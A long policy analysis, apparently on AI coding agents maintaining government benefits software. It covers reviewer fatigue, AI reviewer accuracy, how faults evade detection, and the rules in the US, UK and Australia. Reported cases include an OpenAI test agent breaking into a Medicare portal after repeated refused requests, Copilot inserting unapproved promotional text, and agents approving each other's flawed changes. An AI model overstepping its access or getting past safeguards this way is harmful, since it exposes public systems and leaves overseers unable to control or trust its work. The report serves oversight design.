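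Approval fatigue sets in when people have to approve one request after another and pay less attention to each. As the load grew, the company's median reviewer kept commenting on about three pull requests a month but approved roughly twice as many without comment. This pattern fits approval fatigue, but reviewers may instead have been seeing more trivial changes and sensibly approving them quickly, and the company's review records aren't enough to distinguish the two explanations.

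The share of an agent's permission requests that users accept has the same weakness. Suppose two users each receive 100 requests, two of them harmful. The first judges every request correctly and accepts 98, while the second clicks "yes" without reading and accepts all 100. Their acceptance rates are almost identical, although only the first user stopped the harmful actions. To tell them apart, somebody has to plant harmful requests and count how many each user accepts. An acceptance rate also leaves out everyone who has turned the requests off, as many experienced users of Anthropic's coding agent have.

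Adding an AI reviewer doesn't necessarily make human reviewers more alert. In a controlled study that Yang and colleagues cite, AI-generated reviews shifted expert developers' attention. The developers found more minor problems but no more of the serious ones, and saved no time. In a survey for *Automated Code Review In Practice* (2024), one respondent worried that colleagues would assume that "if any other issue exists, the bot would have written it".

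Some experimental evidence supports naming the person who approves a change. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) cites a 1996 study by Mosier and colleagues in which people who felt accountable for their decisions checked more and showed less automation bias. This supports the strict position, provided approvers expect to be questioned about their decisions. Bodkin and colleagues propose that independent auditors have the people responsible for a piece of work explain it without AI help. They propose this for AI companies, but a benefits department could do much the same by asking an approver why the threshold is £16,910.

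Reviewers' skills may also decline. In randomised experiments by Shen and Tamkin, also cited by Bodkin and colleagues, developers who used AI while learning a new programming library became worse at understanding the concepts, reading code and finding bugs. The participants were learning something new, so the result may not apply to people who already know a system well, but it is more worrying for the developers who will have to replace them.

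### How good AI reviewers are

AI reviewers don't get tired, and they have improved quickly. Yang and colleagues gave several models 1,000 open-source pull requests, each with a known bug, without telling them there was one. The best model, Claude Opus 5, named the bug among its first five findings 71.9 per cent of the time, compared with 47.7 per cent for Claude Opus 4.6, from five months earlier. Opus 5 took about ten minutes per pull request and cost about $3.

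The detailed results are less encouraging for replacing human reviewers with AI. Opus 5 found 79.6 per cent of the bugs that human reviewers had caught before the merge but only 64.2 per cent of those they had missed, so it did worse where a second reviewer would have helped most. On the company's own code, detection fell by up to 25.5 per cent. Across the six large models in the study, the AI reviewer nearly always opened the right file but correctly diagnosed the bug only 56 per cent of the time.

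Some models accepted incorrect descriptions of code. In one task, every model approved code that didn't do what the pull request's description and a comment in the code said it was supposed to do. A wrong threshold labelled "matches the new regulations" could be approved in the same way.

These detection rates don't account for false alarms, because Yang and colleagues counted only whether a reviewer found the known bug. A reviewer that objected to everything would eventually find most bugs but be useless. According to *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?* (2026), language models report errors in correct code, and longer, more detailed instructions can make this worse. In *Automated Code Review In Practice*, a workplace study, developers closed 26.2 per cent of the AI tool's comments without acting on them. Some of those comments may have been right, but each took a developer's time.

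False alarms do more damage when the reviewer can change the code. In *Cross-Model LLM Code Review*, Xiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had two models write solutions to 116 programming-contest problems, then review and correct each other's work or their own. The reviewers couldn't run the programs.

| Writer | Reviewer | Wrong programs fixed | Correct programs broken |
|---|---|---|---|
| Codex GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 4.7 | 26 of 33 | 5 of 83 |
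| Codex GPT-5.5 | Codex GPT-5.5 | 21 of 33 | 6 of 83 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Claude Opus 4.7 | 3 of 10 | 3 of 106 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Codex GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 | 13 of 106 |

Codex, the weaker writer, produced better code after review by either model. Claude's code did not improve when Claude reviewed it, and got worse when Codex did. Contest problems are short and self-contained, and tests would have exposed many of the breakages, so the exact numbers won't carry over to a benefits system. The results still suggest that an AI reviewer should report problems without changing the code, at least until its correction has been tested.

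The strict position also rests on the claim that two copies of a model miss the same faults. Some evidence supports this, but it isn't strong. Song (2026), in *When Does a Second Model Help?*, planted 150 errors in 30 pieces of code and text. The findings of two reviews by the same model overlapped by 52 per cent, against 37 to 46 per cent for reviews by different models. One review from each of two models found 56.7 per cent of the errors, while two reviews by the model that had written the material found 42.7 per cent. However, two reviews by the best outside model did about as well as the mixed pair, so the gain may have come from using a better reviewer rather than a different one. Song worked alone, couldn't verify some of the records and excluded one run for that reason.

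A larger study by Kim and colleagues, which Song cites, covered more than 350 language models, mostly on multiple-choice questions. On one set of tests, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer about 60 per cent of the time. The more accurate models had more errors in common. A public body that buys its AI reviewer from a second company will therefore get some independence, but much less than it might expect.

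The same problem affects tests. *The Specification as Quality Gate* (2026) describes research that found AI-written tests concentrate on the mistakes AI models make and neglect the wider range that people make. Such tests are therefore poorly suited to most benefits systems, which consist of code that people wrote years ago. Some of that code is in COBOL, a programming language from 1959. *Beyond Blind Spots* (2025) had AI models judge 100 COBOL programs with realistic faults and found that they repeatedly missed certain kinds, such as a program using a file before opening it. Those models are now old, and hints from a simple rule-based checker prompted them to re-examine what they had missed.

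Yang and colleagues conclude that the evidence supports removing human reviewers only for narrow, low-consequence changes, which is close to the middle position. This view may not hold for long if detection keeps improving as it did in 2026. But even a better code reviewer won't notice that an agent has misread the law unless the reviewer also has the regulations to check the code against.

### Which lines to read

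Suppose a department has two reviewers who can each read code for four hours a day. At an assumed 400 lines an hour, or nine seconds a line, they read 3,200 lines a day between them. If the department's agents produce 20,000 lines a day, the reviewers read 16 per cent of them. If two people must read each change, as GOV.UK's rule arguably requires for an agent's work, the reviewers cover 8 per cent.

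The department could require its two reviewers to approve every change. They would then have about 1.4 seconds to read each line, and the records would show that a human had approved each change. The department would need 13 reviewers to read all the changes properly.

If it can't hire them, it has to choose which 16 per cent to review. Reviewing pull requests in the order they arrive would be a poor choice, because the reviewers might spend Monday on help pages while a new eligibility rule went live unreviewed. Suppose 3,000 of the day's lines affect who qualifies, how much they get, who can see their records or what the system deletes, and these lines contain 12 of the day's 20 faults. Reviewers who read all 3,000 and catch half the faults there will find six. If they read 3,200 lines at random and catch the same share, they will find between one and two on average, and those faults will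 usually be less serious.

That leaves time to review 200 of the other 17,000 lines. The reviewers could check a random sample for risky changes that were misclassified, or look at changes that affect code elsewhere, which AI reviewers handle badly.

The department can also make better use of the same eight hours. If a benefits officer checks the test households against the regulations, the engineers can spend all their time on the code. The agents can also be told to keep unrelated edits in separate pull requests. Human and AI reviewers both do worse on large changes that mix several things, and an agent can split the work with very little extra effort.

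None of this helps if the risky lines alone exceed what the reviewers can read. With 5,000 risky lines a day, the queue would grow by 1,800 lines daily and reach 36,000 after 20 working days, which is more than 11 days' reading. The software company in He and colleagues' study dealt with its queue by letting more changes skip human review. A public body could instead limit how many high-risk changes its agents may propose in a day, much as Meta caps how many each runbook can merge. The agents would then be idle for part of the day, but that does far less harm than having to reopen decisions about people's benefits.

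## How long do faulty automated changes go unnoticed, and what finds them?

In the last example, reviewers who read the riskiest lines first found six of the day's 20 faults, so the other 14 went live. The three positions also differ on how long such faults last. Supporters of human approval fear that a fault missed at the start will last for months, while supporters of full autonomy expect monitoring to find it soon enough for a rollback to limit the harm. How long a fault lasts depends heavily on what kind it is. People notice within minutes when software crashes, as they did with CrowdStrike's update, but software that runs smoothly and gives wrong answers can keep running for a year or more.

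There is no public record of a faulty change written by an AI agent in a live government system, so the evidence here comes from five related cases. None of them combines AI, government and routine software maintenance. Because somebody eventually noticed all five faults, the cases can't show how long detection typically takes, but they do show how faults stay hidden.

| Case | What ran | When it began | When a responsible person learned | Who noticed | Signal missed | What it involves |
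|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knight Capital | Obsolete trading code on one of eight servers | 1 August 2012, first errors at 8:01 a.m. | About 9:30 a.m. the same day | Senior staff watching the firm's positions | 97 automated emails | Software change |
| Michigan | Fraud findings with no human check | October 2013 | No single date; the practice ended in August 2015 | Claimants and their lawyers | Appeals and complaints | Government, new software |
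| SolarWinds | Tampered updates with valid signatures | March 2020 | December 2020 | FireEye, a customer | Servers contacting an unfamiliar address | Software change, with government among the victims |
| GitHub Copilot | Promotional text in pull requests | Perhaps May 2025 | March 2026, for the users affected | A developer | The text itself, in plain view | AI, but the text was not part of the software |
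| Medicare statistics portal | An OpenAI agent that broke in | 18 June 2026 | OpenAI on 11 August, Services Australia on 11 September | OpenAI, in a later review | Refused requests and a new file on the server | AI and government, but an intrusion |

### Ninety-seven emails at Knight Capital

Knight Capital was a large American stockbroker. The fullest account of its failure is *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), an order by the Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates American financial markets. Knight agreed to the order as part of a settlement, without admitting or denying the findings.

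In July 2012, Knight was adding code to its order router, the program that splits customers' orders and sends them to exchanges. The new code reused a yes/no setting that had once switched on a function called Power Peg. Knight had stopped using Power Peg in 2003 but had left it on its servers. In 2005 it moved the part that counted how many shares the function had already traded, and nobody tested Power Peg afterwards. The move meant that Power Peg would not stop trading when it should if it was switched on again, but this fault did no harm for seven years.

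From 27 July, Knight installed the new code in stages, a few servers at a time. A technician missed one of the eight servers, and nobody checked the work. At 8:01 a.m. on 1 August, an internal system began emailing staff about an error labelled "Power Peg disabled". It sent 97 of these emails before the market opened at 9:30. Knight hadn't designed them as alerts, and staff generally didn't read them.

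When the market opened, the eighth server began sending the same orders repeatedly. In 45 minutes, it turned 212 customer orders into more than 4 million trades. Knight eventually lost over $460 million on them.

Senior staff saw unwanted positions building up when trading opened, so they knew almost immediately that something was wrong, but they couldn't tell what. Their monitoring screen didn't show the limits that applied, fell behind when trading was heavy, and couldn't stop the router. Staff tried to fix the problem by removing the new code from the seven servers that were working correctly. This rollback made things worse because the old code was faulty, and those servers now started running it too.

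Anyone who relies on rollback has to know which change caused the problem. That gets harder when an agent deploys several changes a day, which is a reason to keep releases small and record exactly when each one went live on each server.

The SEC concluded that a simple double-check of the deployment could have averted the event. This supports involving a second person, though that person needed to count the servers that had been updated rather than read the code. The SEC also criticised Knight for not comparing the orders that left the router with those that entered it. Knight made nearly 19,000 trades for each customer order, so an automatic comparison would probably have triggered an alert within seconds.

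### Faults that looked like normal service

Michigan's Unemployment Insurance Agency introduced an automated system called MiDAS in October 2013. The system compared claimants' reports with their employers' and sent a questionnaire to claimants whose records didn't match. Many questionnaires went to online accounts that people had stopped checking after they found work. If a claimant didn't reply in time, the system could find them guilty of fraud without any employee looking at the case. Penalties could reach four times the disputed amount.

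The system caused some of the mismatches itself because it could spread a person's earnings evenly over a quarter. For example, if someone earned $6,500 in the first ten weeks of a 13-week quarter, then lost the job and claimed benefit for the last three, the system would calculate earnings of $500 a week for all 13 weeks. The claimant would appear to have hidden $500 of income in each week on benefit. The calculation runs without an error message and gives the same false result every time.

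The people MiDAS harmed exposed its errors. Claimants complained and appealed while the system was running, and their lawyers sued in April 2015. The agency stopped issuing fully automated fraud findings that August, about 22 months after the launch. It later reviewed 22,427 of those findings and concluded that about 93 per cent were wrong. MiDAS wasn't an agent acting on its own, because it wasn't a language model and the state had chosen how it would work. It is still the closest of the five cases to a wrong eligibility rule.

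Attackers planted the fault at SolarWinds, which sold Orion, a program that organisations used to monitor their networks. They broke into the system that assembled Orion's updates, and from March 2020 the company unknowingly sent out versions with a hidden way in. As many as 18,000 customers installed them, including several US federal departments.

SolarWinds had signed the updates as usual. A digital signature confirms that a file came from a particular publisher and that nobody has altered it since it was signed. The signatures were valid because the attackers altered the software before SolarWinds signed it. They did this while the software was being assembled and left the developers' source code unchanged, so a review of that code would not have found the alteration.

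FireEye, a security company that used Orion, discovered the tampering in December 2020, almost nine months after the first bad update. It was investigating a break-in to its own systems, discovered after staff questioned an unfamiliar device registered to an employee's account. Thousands of other organisations had the same software and hadn't noticed the tampering.

### Copilot's promotional text

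The evidence that Copilot made unapproved changes for ten months is weak, although the case is often cited as an example of an AI agent doing so. *Copilot Edited 1.5 Million Repos. No One Approved That* (Pico, 2026) reports that on 30 March 2026 a developer noticed that Copilot, when asked to correct a typo in a pull request, had also added a tip promoting another product. A search of GitHub for the same wording returned about 1.5 million results.

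Pico describes these as pull requests in the text but as repositories in the title, and one repository can hold thousands of pull requests. The ten months seem to run from May 2025, when Copilot's coding agent launched. That is the earliest possible start, and Pico gives no dated example from then. The article also advertises a product that logs and approves agents' actions.

The text appeared only in pull request descriptions, so no live system changed. GitHub presumably knew about it, since a product is unlikely to start advertising by accident, but the people whose pull requests carried the text did not. The case is still evidence about reviewers, because the tips were in the part of a pull request that people read first and, if the dates are roughly right, a great many people saw one without questioning it. Once somebody was curious enough to search for the wording, it took a few minutes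 to find out how far it had spread.

### Eighty-four days in Australia

In June 2026, OpenAI was testing an unreleased model without the full safeguards of its public products. It asked an agent to research government spending on medicines for skin conditions. According to IT-Online's *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches* (2026), the agent broke into the Medicare Statistics Reporting Service, a portal run by the government agency Services Australia. It ran commands there, retrieved internal files and wrote files of its own. Because the agent broke in from outside and was not maintaining the portal, the case is useful here only as evidence about detection time.

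*When AI Agents Break In, Governments Shouldn't Be Stuck With the Cleanup* (Stone, 2026) reports that the agent got in on 18 June and that OpenAI says it discovered this on 11 August, 54 days later. OpenAI took another 30 days to tell the government, for a total of 84. Its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, told a parliamentary inquiry that the company had waited those 30 days because it wanted to understand more of the facts first. He now thinks it better to give partial information early, according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*.

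At 2.42 a.m. on 10 September, OpenAI emailed its warning to an address meant for security tips from the public. Services Australia's staff found the message at 2.12 p.m. the next day, during a daily check of the inbox, and confirmed the weakness on 15 September. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) compiles these times from documents tabled in parliament. The prime minister's office and the national cybersecurity officials learned of it nine days after the email.

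Services Australia had chances to notice the breach itself. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said the portal had repeatedly rejected the agent's requests before it found a way round, according to Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*. The agent had also left a test file on the server. Security monitoring is meant to catch signs such as a burst of rejected requests followed by commands from a visitor with no account. But the portal was an old, separate system holding statistics that the government considered non-sensitive, and such systems may well get less attention. Kwon agreed at the hearing that the breach "might not have been discovered" without OpenAI's email.

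An agency may also learn of an incident before it learns exactly what happened. The September email to Services Australia said that OpenAI had found no evidence of the model accessing credentials. OpenAI's account had changed by 28 September, when it published *How we will do better for Australia* (2026), and IT-Online lists credentials among the things the model retrieved. An agency that relied on the email might have seen no need to replace its credentials. Neither account mentions access to patients' records, and the deputy prime minister called the impact "relatively minor".

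Other intrusions may have gone unnoticed for longer. OpenAI is reviewing its agents' tests back to November 2025 (The Straits Times, *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare*, 2026), so any it finds from the start of that period will have been missed for most of a year.

### How the warnings got lost

All five cases left traces that somebody could have followed much earlier. The same few problems kept people from following them, and most of these problems are fairly cheap to fix. The estimates of how much sooner each fix would have exposed the fault are inferences, except where a regulator or a company has stated them.

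Michigan's system steadily produced fraud findings, which could easily have been mistaken for success. A department makes the same mistake if it judges an agent by how many pull requests it merges or support tickets it closes. The remedy is to have a caseworker decide a few finished cases again from scratch each week. If 93 per cent of Michigan's findings were wrong from the start, the chance that two picked at random were both right was about 0.5 per cent. One caseworker could have found the problem on the first day, assuming they knew the rules well enough to recognise it. Rarer faults take longer to find. If 2 per cent of decisions are wrong and a caseworker rechecks 20 a week, it takes nearly eight weeks to have a 95 per cent chance of rechecking at least one of the wrong ones.

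At Knight, the emails went to a group of people, none of whom was responsible for responding. The usual practice is to alert a named person on duty and pass the alert to somebody else if there is no reply within a set time, such as ten minutes. Knight would then have had more than an hour to find the missed server before the market opened. The SEC said that the emails were an opportunity to fix the problem in time. Repeated messages should also be combined into a single alert, because people learn to ignore an email that arrives 97 times. At Services Australia, somebody did check the inbox, but only once a day. Checking it constantly would have saved at most a day and a half, and 84 days had already passed before the email arrived.

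OpenAI had kept records of the June test but didn't read the relevant ones until August. It has since introduced an alarm that goes off during a test if a model uses the internet in a way it shouldn't. KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’* reports that Kwon told the inquiry the alarm had allowed the company to warn the government of New South Wales about another hack within 48 hours. This is the best evidence among these cases that a control shortened detection, although it rests on the company's own account of one incident. Information Age reports that OpenAI has about 50 petabytes of records to go through, at a cost of more than $500,000 a day.

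When an agent maintains government software, a program could check every change in production for a matching request and report any unrequested change the same day. It would flag a deletion like the one at PocketOS, though too late to prevent it. It would not flag a change that had a proper ticket but set the wrong threshold.

Claimants in Michigan had to prove that they had not committed fraud, so each complaint looked like an individual dispute. Staff who assume the claimant is wrong will settle cases one at a time and never ask whether the software is at fault. A better rule is for someone to look for other cases decided the same way whenever an appeal succeeds. If the first successful appeals took three months, Michigan could have identified the pattern by early 2014 instead of the summer of 2015.

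SolarWinds customers trusted the tampered Orion updates because they carried a valid signature. The company could have built each update a second time from the same source code on a separate machine and compared the two results. Any difference would have exposed the tampering before release, unless the attackers controlled both machines. This check requires software that comes out identical every time, which can take a lot of work to achieve. Customers could have monitored where their Orion servers sent data, but the hidden code waited for up to two weeks after installation before it contacted the attackers, so a trial lasting a few days would have missed it.

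The same confusion is possible with an agent's work. USWDS requires contributors to sign their code, and GOV.UK's bot records an approval for each library update it merges. Signatures and approvals show which account acted, but not whether £16,190 is the right number.

### Counting the faults that are live

The number of faults live at any time depends on how often new ones arrive and how long each one lasts. Suppose a department's agents deploy 40 changes a week and 2 per cent are faulty, or 0.8 a week. If each fault lasts eight weeks, the number live rises to about 6.4 and then levels off, because the department is finding old faults as fast as new ones arrive. If each lasts one day, the average is 0.11.

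The threshold error in an earlier example cost 50 households £20 a week each, or £1,000 a week. If every fault caused losses at that rate, claimants would lose £6,400 a week if faults took eight weeks to detect, and about £114 a week if they took one day.

Reviewers who catch half the faults before release would halve the first figure. Finding faults in four weeks instead of eight would also halve it, and finding them in a day would cut it to one fifty-sixth. For harm that builds up week by week, a department on a small budget may therefore gain more from faster detection than from human review before release. This doesn't apply to harm that happens all at once, such as the exposure of claimants' records, where the case for human review is much stronger.

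Agents also raise the number of changes. If the department goes from 40 changes a week to 120, the fault rate stays the same and faults still take eight weeks to find, about 19 faults will be live at a time. To get back to 6.4, the department would have to find each fault in about 19 days.

Averages can hide faults that last a long time. Suppose the department finds nine faults in ten within a day, because they break something, while the tenth is a wrong figure that lasts until an annual check a year later. On average, only 0.1 of the quick faults are live at any time. The slow ones arrive at 0.08 a week and last 52 weeks, so about four of them are live. Although the department finds most faults within a day, almost all the faults affecting claimants at any moment are ones nobody knows about. The department can see this only if it records when each fault went live as well as when somebody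 reported it.

### Checking the answers

Uptime monitoring confirms only that a page responds, so it doesn't catch a calculator that uses the wrong threshold. GOV.UK's smoke tests don't catch it either. To find the fault, a check must compare the calculator's answers with the correct ones or detect a change in the calculator's answers.

The quickest method is to run test cases with known answers through the live system every day. A benefits officer works out from the regulations what a set of invented households should receive, and each morning a program submits their claims and compares the results with the officer's figures. A household on £16,900 would expose the swapped digits by the next morning, and a pair of claims dated 30 June and 1 July would expose the agent that overlooked the start date of the new rules.

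A department can run invented claims with known answers through the live system every day. This resembles the hidden tests that some teams run before a release, but it catches more. It covers changes that never went through the release process, such as a setting that somebody edited directly, and figures that take effect later, such as an April threshold that a developer entered in February. The department has to mark the invented claims so that they never lead to a payment, and the agent must not be able to edit the expected answers.

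The method finds faults only in the cases the officer thought to test. A benefit with six types of household and four income bands has 24 combinations to test, even without counting differences in dates.

Comparing results before and after a change can catch some faults. Suppose a department decides 1,000 claims a week and approves 60 per cent. If a faulty change wrongly refuses 2 per cent of all applicants, the approval rate falls to 58 per cent. Chance typically moves the weekly rate by about 1.5 percentage points, so a single week's drop could be due to chance. The department would need around four weeks of decisions to be reasonably confident that the fall was real. A council that decides 100 claims a week would need about 40 weeks.

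A public body can find a fault much faster if it keeps the old version running in the background for a while and compares the two versions on live claims as well as past ones. The department handles 200 claims a day, and the two versions would disagree on about four of them, so there is a 98 per cent chance of at least one disagreement on the first day. Even the small council, with 20 claims a day, would have an 87 per cent chance of seeing one within a working week. When the change is meant to alter who qualifies, disagreements are expected, and a person has to confirm that the new rules explain each one.

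Appeal rates are the slowest signal. The faulty change adds 20 wrong refusals a week to 400 correct ones. If 5 per cent of people appeal in either group, the department gets 21 appeals a week instead of 20, and nobody would notice. The fault is easier to spot if staff record which rule each successful appeal was about. Two successful appeals about the income threshold in one month might stand out if there are normally none. If appeals take eight weeks to decide, though, the department would probably need about three months to see the pattern.

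Many errors never lead to an appeal. People who receive too much have no reason to complain. If an online calculator wrongly shows that someone is ineligible, they may never apply, so there is no decision to appeal against and no record that they were affected.

But appeals can reveal an error that the other checks miss. If the benefits officer has misread the regulations and the software contains the same mistake, its results will match the expected answers. The old and new versions will also agree if both contain the mistake. A tribunal interprets the law independently, so its rulings need to reach the people who maintain the software as well as the caseworker who handled the claim.

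## What present rules require, and where they leave gaps

The three positions also differ on whether existing rules cover agents. If officials must already read a change to a benefit rule before it goes live, public bodies only need to enforce that duty.

An invented variation on the earlier 1 July example makes the rules easier to compare. A US federal agency pays a benefit directly and has an AI agent maintain the software. New regulations lower the income limit, but only for claims made after 1 July. The agent again overlooks the date and writes a test that passes. A second agent approves the change, and the first merges and deploys it without any person having read it. The software then wrongly refuses some people who claimed in June.

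### Approval without a reader

The main security rules for federal systems come from SP 800-53, a catalogue of controls published by the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). Agencies rate each system low, moderate or high by how much harm a security failure would do. Each rating has a baseline, the set of controls an agency starts from.

CM-3 governs changes. STIG Viewer's *Configuration Change Control*, which reproduces the current text, lists it for moderate-impact and high-impact systems. The agency decides which types of change to control. It must then review each proposed change of those types, approve or reject it after explicitly considering security and privacy, and record the decision.

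In the invented case, the agency could produce a proposal, a review, an approval and a record. CM-3 doesn't require the reviewer to read the code, and it doesn't explicitly rule out an agent as the approver. The agency could therefore satisfy the wording even if no one noticed the missing date, although an auditor might well object.

A human reviewer could also comply with CM-3 and miss the error. The control focuses on security and privacy, and a wrong income limit usually threatens neither. Another control, CM-4, requires the agency to analyze a change before making it, but only for effects on security and privacy.

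The ratings have the same limitation. An online calculator that tells people whether they qualify may store no personal data, so an agency could reasonably rate it low. CM-3 would then not apply, because it isn't in the low baseline, even though a wrong figure could deter thousands of people from claiming.

CM-5, which restricts who can make changes, applies at all three ratings, according to STIG Viewer's *Access Restrictions for Change*. Under NIST's explanation, reproduced in the Center for Threat-Informed Defense's *NIST 800-53 CM-5*, organisations let "only qualified and authorized individuals" access systems to initiate changes. An individual is normally a person, which suggests that an agent isn't allowed to initiate a change by itself. But the agency could argue that the engineer who gave the agent its task and account initiated everything that followed.

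Dual authorisation, an optional addition to CM-5, would on any ordinary reading rule out two agents approving each other's work. In an older edition of the catalogue, reproduced by STIG Viewer, NIST explained that the two individuals who approve a change must have enough skill to judge whether it correctly implements what the agency approved. However, Open Security Architecture marks the enhancements that belong to a baseline, and dual authorisation is not marked. Each agency chooses whether to adopt it and for which parts of a system. NIST's control on separation of duties, AC-5, similarly leaves agencies to identify the duties that need different people.

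At USWDS, these controls alone wouldn't have required GSA to name someone outside the new team to approve each change. It is also uncertain how far they apply to a public repository, because they cover changes to a "system", and the design system's code becomes part of another agency's system only when that agency updates. The agency then has to control the update like any other change. Checking the shared code therefore falls to dozens of agencies, and each may treat the update as routine.

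### Cloud services that deploy without asking

Suppose instead that the agency rents its eligibility software as a cloud service and the provider's agent makes the change. Cloud services for federal agencies come under FedRAMP, the Federal Risk and Authorization Management Program. Under its older process, providers had to ask permission before making some significant changes. In February 2026, FedRAMP announced in *Delivering Significant Change* (2026) that any provider could choose to notify customers instead. Its reason was that requiring permission had encouraged companies to build separate government versions of their products.

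The current rules are in FedRAMP's *Significant Change Notification* (2026). Providers have been able to adopt them since 4 July 2026, and they become compulsory for existing services from January 2027, with some time allowed for the transition. They distinguish three types of change that a provider can make without a new assessment:

- **Routine recurring changes** need no notice. They include regular patches and the normal fixes and improvements of a development cycle. FedRAMP notes that such changes are "often entirely automated and may occur without human intervention".
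- **Adaptive changes**, such as a larger feature that took several weeks to develop, need a notice within ten business days after the provider finishes.
- **Transformative changes**, such as moving to a different data centre, need notices 30 and ten business days beforehand and further notices afterwards.

For adaptive and transformative changes, the provider must give the name and title of whoever approved the change. This implies that a person approved it, but not that they read the code.

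An edit to an income limit would probably not trigger any of these requirements. FedRAMP's *Significant Changes*, which describes the older process, cites NIST's definition of a significant change as one likely to "substantively affect the security or privacy posture of a system". The edit doesn't do that, so the provider would have nothing to classify. Even if the provider did treat the edit as significant, it would most likely count as routine, and the agency would receive no notice in either case.

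Routine changes needed no agency approval under the older process either, so this isn't a new concession to AI. The arrangement is sensible for a security patch, since few agencies could usefully review a provider's code. Providers must also keep records of how they evaluated potential significant changes and show them to FedRAMP on request, and FedRAMP can make a provider with a poor track record seek approval in advance. But these powers all concern security, so an agency that wants to know when its eligibility rules change has to require notice in its contract.

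### AI that decides and AI that writes the rule

In April 2025, the White House Office of Management and Budget (OMB) issued two memoranda on AI for federal agencies, M-25-21 on using it and M-25-22 on buying it. M-25-21 applies most of its safeguards to "high-impact" AI, whose output is a principal basis for decisions with legal or similarly serious effects on people. For these uses, an agency needs an independent review before an official accepts the risk, and it must keep monitoring how the AI performs.

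The rules plainly cover a model that reads a claim and recommends refusing it. The agent in the invented case is harder to classify because it never sees a claim. It writes a rule that conventional software applies to everyone. The better argument is that the rules cover the agent too, because its output, the income limit, is a principal basis for every decision that follows. One faulty edit can also affect far more people than one faulty recommendation. An agency could still argue that the agent is a programmer's tool and that the software making the decisions isn't AI.

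The definition is broad enough for this second reading, so the AI rules can cover coding agents. But an agency can plausibly choose the narrower reading, which leaves a gap. GSA's AI strategy shows how that might happen. It sorts the agency's AI activities into three tiers and puts a general chatbot that writes first-draft code in the lowest, together with summarising meeting notes (GSA, 2025). That classification is reasonable for a draft that a developer will read, but not for an agent that deploys its own code.

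GSA (2026) updated its AI directive on 11 March. The directive covers GSA's employees and contractors, the systems others run on its behalf and the AI it buys. Like OMB's purchasing memorandum, it excludes common commercial products that contain some AI but aren't mainly used for it. A coding agent that merges changes is surely used mainly for its AI, but if it arrives as a new feature of a code-hosting service the agency already pays for, it could come into use without anyone asking whether the directive covers it. GSA says an oversight committee takes in proposed uses and identifies those that affect rights or safety, but the committee can do this only for uses it knows about.

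Even a high-impact label wouldn't require anyone to read the faulty edit. The review and monitoring apply to the agency's use of the agent, so an official might approve the agent in March and never hear about the July income limit. This is like approving a whole class of changes, as under the middle position, but without any sorting to keep eligibility rules out of the class.

### The contractor's agent

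GSA's March draft of its new contract terms for AI, *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), would have required a contractor to disclose, within 30 days of the award, every AI system it used in performing the contract. After criticism from industry, GSA narrowed the terms in June and again in the final clause, which it issued on 28 September.

The final clause applies only if the government buys a product in which a language model is a material feature and government data goes directly into the model or comes out of it. Mondaq's *GSA Issues Final Rule On Large Language Model Procurements* (2026) says the clause does not apply when the contractor uses the model only in its own "internal business, back-office, operational, or performance-support systems". Legal 500's *GSA’s New AI Contracting Clause* (2026) describes the clause as covering the delivery of AI rather than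 its use.

A contractor that sells the agency ordinary eligibility software and uses its own AI agent to maintain it would therefore probably fall outside the clause. The rules do leave a gap here, since GSA considered requiring disclosure of such tools and then issued a clause that exempts them. The March draft wouldn't have fully closed the gap, because GSA meant it for contracts for "Artificial Intelligence capabilities", and a contract to maintain a benefits system might not have counted as one.

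Other rules still apply to the contractor's work. For example, the Department of Education's *Configuration Management Standard* (2023) binds contractors and outside service providers to the department's controls on changes, so the department can insist on approving a contractor's change. But it may not learn that nobody at the contractor read the change first, and its own approver may assume that somebody did. The contracting officer, who manages the contract, can extend GSA's clause to a contractor's internal tools, according to FedScoop's *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*. Officers have little reason to do so if they don't know that an agent is involved.

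The rules are stronger when the agency buys the agent itself. MeriTalk's *GSA’s New AI Contract Safeguards Take Effect* reports that since 19 October the supplier has had to provide "commercially reasonable means to implement human oversight, intervention, and traceability". If the system records its intermediate steps, the agency must be able to see a summary of them. The clause doesn't require an explanation of the model's internal reasoning. That limit is sensible, since the agent's "confession" at PocketOS established little. The agency could use these means to stop an agent and trace what it did, but the clause as reported doesn't require the agency to use them or to have anyone read a change.

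### What the security agencies advise

The strongest official wording on human approval is in non-binding joint guidance from security agencies. The US National Security Agency (NSA, 2026) announced it on 30 April with agencies from Australia, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. The guidance, *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (Australian Signals Directorate, 2026), advises organisations to use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks and never to give them broad or unrestricted access to critical systems. Read literally, this would keep agents away from eligibility rules entirely.

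The guidance also describes how to control riskier actions, presumably because some organisations will go further. It recommends that several agents approve actions with moderate stakes, and that a person also approve those with high stakes. Organisations should classify actions by their likely impact, how likely an error is and whether anyone can reverse it. On that basis, a change to an income limit should count as high impact, because the agency can restore the old code but can't easily find everyone it wrongly turned away.

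A second agent's approval would therefore not be enough in the invented case. But for moderate-stakes changes, the agencies recommend approval by multiple agents without requiring them to run on different models, so two copies of the same model, with the same blind spots, could approve a change. The agencies also don't specify how closely a person must review a high-stakes change before approving it. An official who approved one based only on a summary would comply, although the agencies recommend checking critical outputs against several sources. For an eligibility rule, those sources should include the regulations.

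The scenarios in the guidance mostly involve attackers or agents with too much access. In one, an agent that installs security patches also deletes the firewall logs because an insider added that request to the same instruction. The agencies deal with this by keeping logs out of the agent's reach and holding any request to delete them until a person approves it. These controls are good, but they would not address an accidental error about a date by an authorised agent.

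In June, Australia's Digital Transformation Agency (2026), which sets the government's technology policy, published an addendum on agents to its AI technical standard, with the stated aim of "robust oversight and accountability". In July, the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) repeated that high-impact or sensitive actions need human approval.

In Britain, GOV.UK and other teams already follow their own working rules alongside the joint guidance. GOV.UK's rule that two of its people should review a change would stop the invented edit if the team applied it to agents. The official guidance on coding assistants makes developers responsible for code they accept, but when an agent merges its own work, no developer has accepted it. The nearest equivalent is whoever switched the agent on.

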